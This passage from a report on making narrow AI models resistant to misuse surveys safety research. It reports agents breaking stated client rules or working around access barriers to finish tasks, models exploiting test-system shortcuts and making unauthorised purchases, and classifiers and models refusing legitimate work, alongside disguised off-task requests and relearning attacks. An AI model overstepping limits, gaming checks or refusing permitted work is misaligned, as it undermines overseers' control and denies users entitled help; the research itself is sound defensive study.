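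Cybersecurity shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers interrupted 42% of one benchmark run with Fable 5 and 5% with the later Opus 5. The drop suggests that much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. The classifiers still block requests to look for flaws in compiled programs (software without its readable source code) because attackers do this more often than defenders, though some people have innocent reasons to do it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but turned away more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before Astra's release, warned that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended and might interrupt work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

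Users of a translation student that lacks the hazardous knowledge would avoid these interruptions, but a code-security student would still need the filters, and its customers' ordinary work would trigger them.

### Telling or training a general model to do one job

A company that wants a specialist product usually adapts a general model instead of training one from scratch. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt might tell the model to answer questions about insurance claims and decline everything else. This is the cheapest way to limit a model's scope, and several studies have measured how well the limit holds.

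*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared the system prompt with methods that involve training. The researchers used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. In each experiment they chose one or more permitted tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and treated everything else as off-task. They usually trained on 2,048 permitted and 2,048 off-task requests. They then tested the model on the same kinds of requests and on kinds that had not appeared in training, such as recipe requests.

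One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the correct answer to permitted requests and a fixed refusal to the others. Another was circuit breakers, a technique that other researchers had designed to stop dangerous answers. It disturbs the model's internal states on unwanted requests, so that the model can no longer produce a coherent answer. If $r$ stands for the model's internal states before this training and $r'$ for its states afterwards, the training minimises:

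$$L = \alpha\,\lVert r'(x_a) - r(x_a)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_r),\, r'(x_r))\big)$$

Here $x_a$ is a permitted request, $x_r$ is an off-task one, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change during training. The first term keeps the states on permitted requests close to their original values. The second term reaches zero once the new states on off-task requests are at right angles to the old ones.

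With a system prompt alone, the model rejected only 42% of off-task requests of unfamiliar kinds in tests on classification and text generation, and only 28% in tests on mathematics and programming. Circuit breakers raised these figures to 79% and 96%, although the results varied a good deal between experiments. Supervised fine-tuning worked best when the training set contained many kinds of off-task request, and circuit breakers did better when it contained few. Using one after the other often kept the advantages of both.

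Yunis and colleagues also trained a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal states to decide whether a request is on-task. It performed well throughout their tests, though it sometimes rejected permitted requests. They describe relevance filters in general as brittle and easy to bypass, so these results are best treated as applying to ordinary requests.

These methods are useful to developers because a model that refuses 96% of off-task requests makes a more focused product. They are limited as protection against misuse because the loss function rewards disturbed internal states on the off-task requests seen in training, but does not check whether the model has lost the underlying knowledge. A disguised request may not produce the same disturbance.

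### When the off-task request is disguised

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness on a much larger scale in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialist agents, such as one that schedules medical appointments. Each prompt set out the agent's role, what it should and should not do, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard reply to off-task requests and some examples. The researchers then gave each prompt to 20 open-weight models from six families.

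Every agent received 50 questions within its own subject, which three people had checked, and 3,351 off-task questions from a standard collection of exam questions. It also received the same off-task questions after another model had rewritten them to look like the agent's normal business. A separate model checked the rewritten questions and found that over 98% still asked for the same thing. With versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, each model faced more than 220,000 test items.

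The overall score combines the share of on-task questions that the agent accepted ($A$) with its refusal rates for direct ($R_d$) and disguised ($R_a$) off-task questions:

$$S = \frac{2AR}{A + R}, \qquad R = \frac{R_d + R_a}{2}$$

The results below are for English, in per cent.

| Model (billions of parameters) | On-task accepted | Direct off-task refused | Disguised off-task refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
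| Mistral (24) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Ministral (8) | 75 | 70 | 6 | 50 |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Qwen-3 (8) | 88 | 99 | 46 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 99 | 80 | 36 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 98 | 57 | 35 | 63 |
| Phi-4 (15) | 95 | 84 | 28 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini (4) | 67 | 35 | 41 | 49 |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 74 | 94 | 18 | 64 |
| Gemma-3 (12) | 93 | 39 | 11 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |
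| Llama-3.1 (8) | 100 | 25 | 2 | 24 |

The failure rate on disguised off-task questions matters most for misuse, and the overall score can obscure it. Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters scores 78, one of the better results, because it refused nearly every direct off-task question, but it failed to refuse 71% of the disguised ones. Across that model, Llama-3.3 and the larger Gemma-3, agents failed to refuse 12% of direct questions and 83% of disguised ones. (Lei and colleagues' text gives 70.72% for the disguised questions, but that is the difference between the two rates.) Mistral refused disguised questions far more reliably than the others, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it was meant to answer. The paper also shows examples of the closed assistants ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 leaving their assigned role.

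All 12 models in the table refused disguised questions more often in Hindi than in English. For some, this is partly because they refuse more of everything in Hindi. Mistral, for instance, accepted only 49% of its legitimate Hindi questions. But the large Qwen model accepted 98% of its legitimate Hindi questions and refused 62% of the disguised ones, about twice its English rate.

Two remedies that add text to the prompt helped. One is meant to bring the model back to its instructions, the other to the core of the user's question. Lei and colleagues report gains of up to 41% for Llama-3.3 from the first and up to 23% from the second. Steering the models by changing their internal activity did little. The two prompt remedies cost almost nothing, so a company that uses a system prompt has little reason not to add them.

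The off-task questions were ordinary exam questions, so a failure usually means that an agent such as an appointment scheduler answered an algebra question. The test did not measure the agents' refusal training, which might still have stopped a question about a pathogen. The result shows that the scope limit adds little protection of its own against misuse once a user disguises a request. Any remaining protection comes from the refusal training and filters that a general assistant would also have.

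### Agents that cross a stated line to finish a job

In *OffTopicEval*, a user tries to pull the model away from its task. A model may also cross a boundary without being attacked, if it can reach its objective only by doing so. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this in penetration testing, where a client pays someone to break into its own systems and says which parts are off limits. The researchers work at dreadnode, a security and AI company.

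They built 30 practice tasks in which the agent had to recover a hidden piece of text that it could reach only by breaking the client's rules. In one, the agent had an ordinary account on a helpdesk system and had to check whether that account could read a restricted ticket. The only way to read the ticket was to reassign it, and the client had forbidden changing a ticket's owner. The correct behaviour was to try the permitted route and stop when it failed.

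Eight models attempted each task three times with no restrictions and three times under each of two wordings of the client's rules, for 2,160 runs in total. Under the rules, an agent could recover the hidden text only by breaking them, so an automatic check counted each recovery as a violation. It found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. Agents can also break a rule and then fail to finish, so a separate AI judge read the remaining runs and found another 331 violations. With both checks, the estimated share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% for the best model to 66% for the worst.

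The judge probably overcounts violations. In an audit of its decisions, it missed none of the 36 violations, and its only mistakes were flagging runs that had stayed within the rules. Caldwell and colleagues call the study a pilot and treat the rates as an upper bound, because an agent doing real work often has a permitted way to reach its goal.

Ability and obedience varied separately. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed within the rules 35.6 points more often. Stating the rules in a formal document with numbered sections made no significant difference compared with a short casual message from the client, so developers are unlikely to solve the problem by drafting instructions more carefully. The extra reminders in *OffTopicEval* did help, but there the model failed to recognise off-task requests, whereas a ScopeBench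 agent has a plainly stated rule and an incentive to ignore it.

Tests of Astra suggest that training can improve this quickly. OpenAI put models in simulated offices where they hit a barrier, such as an access error, and counted how often they looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. On extremely hard hacking problems with a tempting shortcut through the surrounding test system, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

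In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of tests when it had no written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and in 8% when it had one. Astra caused them in 3.4% of tests without the policy and 3% with it. Instructions therefore reduce these outcomes, but better training reduced them more.

Astra also followed the developer's instructions in 99.99% of tests in which a user tried to override them. This is much better than any result in *OffTopicEval*, and it may mean that the newest closed models also keep to a system prompt more reliably. The two tests measure different failures, though, because an override attempt openly conflicts with the developer's instruction, while a disguised request works by appearing to comply with it.

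### Fine-tuned specialists and small models

Fine-tuning a model for a specialism may weaken the refusals that its original developer trained in. Training on specialist examples rewards the model for completing every request in its field. The examples may include no refusals of dangerous requests, so the training may do nothing to preserve the old behaviour. Yunis and colleagues considered it an open question whether fine-tuned models stay robust on unfamiliar requests or are as brittle as models with only a system prompt. They also cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to reject unsafe prompts still behaved unsafely in some cases. In that work, methods that adjust only a small part of the model struck a better balance.

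This matters most where the fine-tuned model runs outside the original developer's service. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the attacks that its model's refusals had missed, but a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own servers has no such classifiers unless it builds them. OpenAI has to train and tune its classifiers of internal model activity separately for each model, because the activity patterns differ. A developer with 30 specialist models would need 30 versions of these classifiers, or would have to show that the specialists do not need them.

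Small models can resist attack well if their developer trains them for it. In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra. Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three. The table shows the percentage of the fixed set of attacks that each model refused with no classifiers running.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
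|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Luna refused far more of the attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, partly because attacker models had aimed these prompts at the older generation. It was much weaker than Astra on biology, where about a quarter of the attacks succeeded against Luna, compared with 2% to 3% against Astra. It did better than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Refusing too many legitimate requests would make Luna a poor specialist.

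Size alone predicted little in *OffTopicEval* either. Smaller models were usually worse at staying on task, and Ministral refused only 6% of disguised questions while the larger Mistral refused 76%. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 did better than the 235-billion-parameter version, mainly because it refused more of the disguised questions. Together with the weak link Davies found between capability and resistance, this suggests that a model's resistance depends more on how its developer trained it than on its size or capability.

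A small, cheap model can still have hazardous abilities. OpenAI treats Luna as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, the level at which its rules require special safeguards. If a developer distilled a general student of Luna's quality and told it to handle only insurance claims, the student would still need the same protections as a general assistant.

In the earlier model of an attacker's gain, a scope limit can lower $p$ but leaves $C$ at the general model's level. If refusal training and classifiers let 5% of campaigns through, a system prompt stops 29% of those (the share of disguised questions it stopped for the large Qwen model), and the layers fail independently, then $p$ falls from 0.05 to about 0.036 and the attacker's expected gain falls from 0.02 to about 0.014. This modest improvement could disappear if fine-tuning for the specialism weakened the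 refusals. A general model told or tuned to do one job is therefore still a general model, and a developer that wants to call it narrow has to show that it fails at hazardous tasks with the scope limit switched off.

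## Training experiments: whether a student can be built without the hazardous ability

Several research groups have trained language models to lack a chosen ability and then tried to restore it. The second step is the more important test, because a model can fail an exam on a subject that its weights still encode. The usual method is a relearning attack, in which researchers fine-tune the model on material from the missing subject and measure how fast its performance recovers. They compare this with how fast a model never trained on the subject learns it. Most of the experiments used harmless subjects, such as Korean or medicine, in place of weapons knowledge. The researchers who used medicine did so because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities.

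### Two students that behave alike

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a student's starting weights. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half of them English and half Korean. English represented the abilities a developer wants to keep, and Korean the ability it wants to remove. They also trained a model of the same design on the English half alone and used it as the teacher.

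Two students then learned to imitate this teacher on both languages, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. By the end of distillation, each student's probabilities nearly matched the teacher's. On an ordinary test, both students would have looked like models that had never learned Korean.

The researchers then fine-tuned both students and the teacher on Korean text for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and used the best result for the attacker from each model. The student initialized from the bilingual model regained Korean quickly. The student initialized from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The pattern was the same when the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

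The likely explanation is that distillation compares only outputs. The bilingual student could match the teacher by changing how it used its knowledge of Korean, so most of that knowledge could stay in its weights. In this small test, the student with random starting weights roughly met Google DeepMind's standard for complete removal, because relearning took about as much training as learning from nothing. The bilingual student did not meet the standard, although the two students' answers were almost identical.

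### Unlearning in the teacher, then distilling

Developers rarely have a teacher that was never trained on the hazardous material. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the bilingual model as the teacher, after first applying unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model. They tried three methods. The first raises the model's error on the unwanted material while lowering it on the rest. The second trains the model to give all possible next words equal probability on the unwanted material. The third pushes the model's internal states on that material towards a random direction.

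All three methods suppressed the model's Korean, but a relearning attack quickly restored it in each case. The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same design with random starting weights. These students relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer contain usable Korean.

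Flaws in the unlearning also pass to the student. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with the random-direction method got 62% of the wanted problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher unlearned with the even-predictions method. The student distilled from the random-direction teacher relearned the unwanted skill more easily than the other student, though less easily than its own teacher did.

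Starting from random weights is expensive because it also throws away everything useful. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper version called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer unlearns the ability, damages the model's weights with random noise, and then repairs the damaged model by distilling from the undamaged one. The damage follows this formula:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

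Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning and $N$ for random numbers like those used to initialize a new model. $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is kept, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights don't change, and with both settings at 1 the student starts from random weights. The researchers compared UNDO with competing methods at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, where each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 0.06 times a random number.

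More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take more computing. In the language test, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data (about 200,000 of the 2 billion tokens in the language test), whereas a developer that filters has to sort all of it.

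The one test close to a real hazard gave weaker results. It used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of UNDO, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B, a general model with about 2 billion parameters. The model relearned the biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers blame the repair stage, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They expect a developer with more computing power to do better but did not test this.

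For a company that already distils small models to save money, the extra work is modest. It would run unlearning on a copy of its teacher and then distil as planned, provided the student starts from random or heavily damaged weights.

### Specialists built on a general base

Most specialist products start from a general base model, so a model fine-tuned on insurance claims, for example, resembles the student that began as the bilingual model. It is probably a weaker safeguard, because nobody has tried to suppress its hazardous abilities. It may answer questions about pathogens badly because fine-tuning pushes it towards talking about claims, and a little more training could restore its ability to answer them.

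Earlier work on fine-tuning supports this reading. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Further training on a task that needs a hidden ability then revives that ability with few examples. A specialist's poor score on hazardous questions is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, unless the developer also knows what its starting weights contained.

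A student trained from random starting weights can still learn off-task knowledge from its training data. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A student trained to help with laboratory protocols could also learn about dangerous pathogens if its teacher mentioned them while explaining a routine procedure. The developer can reduce this risk by reading or filtering what the teacher writes, which is easier for a narrow task than for a general pretraining collection.

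Reading the data would not catch everything if subliminal learning turns out to be general. In this effect, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) investigates, a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated material. For example, if a teacher instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though it can cross between models when the training requests are broad. Its generality is disputed, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to one fine-tuning method. These studies concern preferences and other traits. Passing on a working knowledge of virology takes far more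 information than passing on a fondness for cats, so the effect is a weak reason to expect that hazardous skills will travel through harmless text.

### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

The other way to get clean starting weights is to keep the hazardous material out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models, the largest in these experiments, from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They targeted the biology that WMDP covers.

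The filter used a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. The strict version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it labeled harmless. This two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used in training. Developers of some biological design tools already do similar filtering by leaving out viral data, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

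Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the four-option WMDP biology test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that shows the model each answer separately and bases the score on the probability the model assigns to each one. The filtered models scored at about chance level on that version. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge did not fall.

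The relearning attack used 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted it throughout, while earlier safeguards applied after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. The result for ordinary fine-tuning matters more for specialist products. When the researchers trained the models further on encyclopaedia text unrelated to weapons, the circuit-breaker safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. A company could therefore fine-tune a filtered base model for its own trade without accidentally restoring what the filter removed.

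The main gap is that a filtered model can still read and reason about documents it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it unaided, so the model may add little. That is more reassuring about isolated facts than about long technical papers that a beginner would need help to follow.

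The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by training models on deliberately false biology. This failed, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text can make a model less robust to some attacks after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is more effective against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without specific knowledge. If they are right, filtering should work better for the details of a pathogen than for skills a model picks up from all kinds of text.

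### Filtering word by word

Hazardous and harmless material often appear in the same document. An article about hydroponic farming may include a sentence on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the pretraining text. In one version, training ignored the model's errors on those tokens. A stricter version also replaced them with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

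One study trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medical content. After strict token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. After document filtering, it matched an ordinary model trained with about a 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, and their performance in biology fell slightly. When the models answered consumers' medical questions in their own words, the token-filtered model was correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

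Some of those wrong answers were fluent, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A student that lacks knowledge of a subject can still mislead a legitimate user who asks about it, so the developer needs to train it to refuse. Rathi and Radford found that strict token filtering made this easier. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

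In relearning attacks on the largest models, strict token filtering took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning did, and document filtering took 1.5 times as many. Filtering depends on good labels, because even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made it much less effective. Filtering more aggressively and training larger models partly made up for poor labels, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

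### Training against the subject as well

A model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the removed subject, but an attacker can supply it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder by also training the model against the subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens in their collection. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which make the training text more probable under the model, they took one reverse step to make text from the most medical quarter of the removed data less probable.

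They then counted how many tokens of medical research text from the PubMed database an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the counts in millions.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with reverse steps (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
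| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER took just over 20 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, even though the largest had about nine times as much pretraining as the smallest. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective with size applies to models before an attack. The larger filtered model starts further behind, but Glarou and Jaggi's attacker did not need more text to catch up.

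The attacker recovered the ability from every model, and every figure in the table is small in absolute terms. For example, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 16 books of 100,000 words. Undoing document filtering took less text than one such book.

This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models withstood 305 million tokens. Those models were larger and had far more pretraining, but the difference in measurement probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi based their threshold on how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can improve as the model learns their vocabulary and layout. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which require knowing the content. On medical questions, the DETER models remained worse than the document-filtered ones even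 after a longer attack, although by then they were no better protected than the token-filtered ones. An attacker who wants answers to difficult questions therefore probably needs more text than the table suggests.

DETER also damaged knowledge closely related to its target. In the largest model, error on biology questions rose more than three times as much as error on general questions. A laboratory-protocol student trained against pathogens in this way would probably become somewhat worse at harmless microbiology.

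### Several capability profiles from one training run

Filtering needs a separate training run for each set of abilities that a developer wants to offer. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to avoid this by confining knowledge of a subject to a small part of the network, which the developer can delete after training. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, letting text labelled as biology change only the weights reserved for it, and then set those weights to zero.

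An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the biology knowledge, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The model also needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The method's main advantage appeared when labels were missing. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish, because those weights already handled the language. Under filtering, the model trained on the unlabelled Spanish with no separate weights to contain it.

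Roland and colleagues extended their removable modules, described earlier, to several subjects at once. They define a capability profile as the set of abilities that a version of the model is meant to have. Every profile includes a core of general ability and either includes or excludes each sensitive subject, so four subjects give $2^4 = 16$ possible profiles.

The main network is always active, and each sensitive subject has its own small module alongside it. The main network and the virology module process each batch of virology text together. Training on these batches always updates the module, and in the main experiment it also updated the main network about half the time. During training on general text, a random module is occasionally switched on so that the main network works equally well with or without one. To serve a profile, the developer switches off the modules that the profile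 excludes.

The developer cannot simply compare raw prediction errors across subjects, because some subjects are harder to predict than others and each further reduction in error costs more computing than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert errors into training time:

$$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\text{BL}}, D_i)\big)}$$

Here $\ell(M, D_i)$ is the error of model $M$ on unseen text from subject $i$, and $M_{\text{BL}}$ is an ordinary baseline model trained on everything. The curve $L_i$ gives the baseline's error on that subject after any number of training steps, and its inverse $L_i^{-1}$ gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached a given error. If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps, and a model without the virology module predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 40,000, that model's compute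 ratio on virology is 0.4. The ideal ratio is 1 or more for every subject in the profile and 0 for every subject outside it.

In small models, the compute ratio stays well above 0 even when removal works well. In a preliminary test on children's stories, the researchers treated certain plots as the sensitive subjects. On one excluded plot, the ratio was 0.61 with modules and 0.65 with filtering, although the filtered model had never seen a story with that plot. Most of what a small model needs to predict a story is ordinary English, which it learns from the other stories.

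The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of web text, research papers and computer code. The four sensitive subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that represented specialised or private code. The modular model performed close to separately filtered models on both kept and removed subjects. An attack with about half a million tokens from a missing subject largely restored ability in that subject in a model that had gone through unlearning, but restored much less in the modular and filtered models.

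The fivefold saving comes from comparing this single run with five filtered ones. The saving would be larger for all sixteen profiles, and the modules kept their abilities when several were switched on together. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the modular model had a compute ratio of 0.60 on excluded subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on removed subjects fell further behind the baseline as size increased, and the modular models stayed close to the filtered ones. Roland and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, so the evidence is weaker at those sizes. The attacker's half-million tokens also became a smaller share of the training data as the models grew, which makes the larger models look more resistant. The researchers acknowledge this, and expect an attacker with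 much more text to recover part of a missing subject even from a filtered model.

### Removing a hazard or building up from a task

These methods mostly start from a general model and remove its hazardous abilities. The developer has to name each hazard in advance, find the relevant text among hundreds of billions of tokens, and remove it without losing too much related material. Any hazard that nobody named stays in the model. According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* found 98% of its target material, but only 44% of what it flagged belonged in that category.

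A developer who builds a narrow student from scratch for one task chooses what it should learn rather than what to remove, and other abilities are absent unless they come in by accident. For example, a translation student might start with random weights and train only on sentences and the teacher's translations of them. The developer would not need to decide whether a rare branch of chemistry is dangerous, because the student would learn little chemistry beyond the vocabulary.

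Every language task requires general language ability, which takes a large amount of varied text to acquire. Roland and colleagues saw this in an earlier modular design that gave each subject its own module with no shared network. It performed poorly on subjects with little data because each module had to learn basic language structure separately. A student trained only on laboratory protocols would probably have the same problem.

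Roland and colleagues also tested a workable compromise called model branching. They first trained a base model on the core data alone, leaving out all four sensitive subjects, and then fine-tuned a copy for each subject. The copies nearly matched the filtered models, both in the abilities they kept and in those they lacked. Fine-tuning small add-on sets of weights worked about as well as fine-tuning whole copies, though the add-ons interfered with one another when combined. A developer of specialists could likewise train one base model with the hazards filtered out and then distil each task into a copy of it. The expensive base training would happen only once, and the encyclopaedia test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that harmless specialisation would not undo the filtering.

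The laboratory-protocol student would start as a base model without dangerous virology knowledge and then be distilled on routine procedures. Roland and colleagues accept that a wanted ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from an unwanted one when the two overlap heavily. They overlap heavily in code security, so this approach hardly helps with the code-security student.

### How far the results carry over

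The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They did not train it to follow instructions. Developers would distil their students from far more capable teachers and then train them to be useful, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. The trends with size are mostly encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that they could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

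Another weakness is that the stand-in subjects are easier to separate than the hazardous ones. Korean is easy to tell from English, and medicine is mostly easy to tell from philosophy, but dangerous virology shades into ordinary virology with no clear boundary for a classifier to use. The tests also measured how well models predict text or choose answers, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may need help working out why an experiment failed.

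The attackers in these studies used little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they note that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would need rarer expertise. A state programme could pay for that, but a lone beginner probably could not.

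Most customers of a narrow student could not attempt these attacks if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and does not sell fine-tuning. They could only write requests and paste in documents. Against these users, a student with a filtered base has an advantage over a general assistant, because a successful jailbreak would reach a model with little hazardous knowledge of its own. In the earlier model of misuse, the size of this advantage depends on $C$, the attacker's chance of success with the model's help. Neither a compute ratio nor a multiple-choice test score can be converted into $C$, which depends on what a person manages to do with the model's answers.

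## Trials with people and reports of misuse: which kind of help matters

Researchers can estimate $C$ and $B$, an attacker's chances of success with and without an AI system, by giving the system to some volunteers, withholding it from others and setting both groups the same tasks. The kind of help matters as well as the amount, because a narrow student blocks only some kinds. An assistant can coach a beginner through a standard procedure or supply specialist knowledge, such as which materials a particular experiment needs. A translation student would do neither, but a laboratory-protocol student would coach, and it would know much ordinary biology even if its developer had left out dangerous pathogens.

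### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Staff taught safety but no technique, so participants had to find their own procedures and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample.

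The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, and used only harmless materials. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling two loops of DNA called plasmids, and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimated how much they help when filters don't block their answers.

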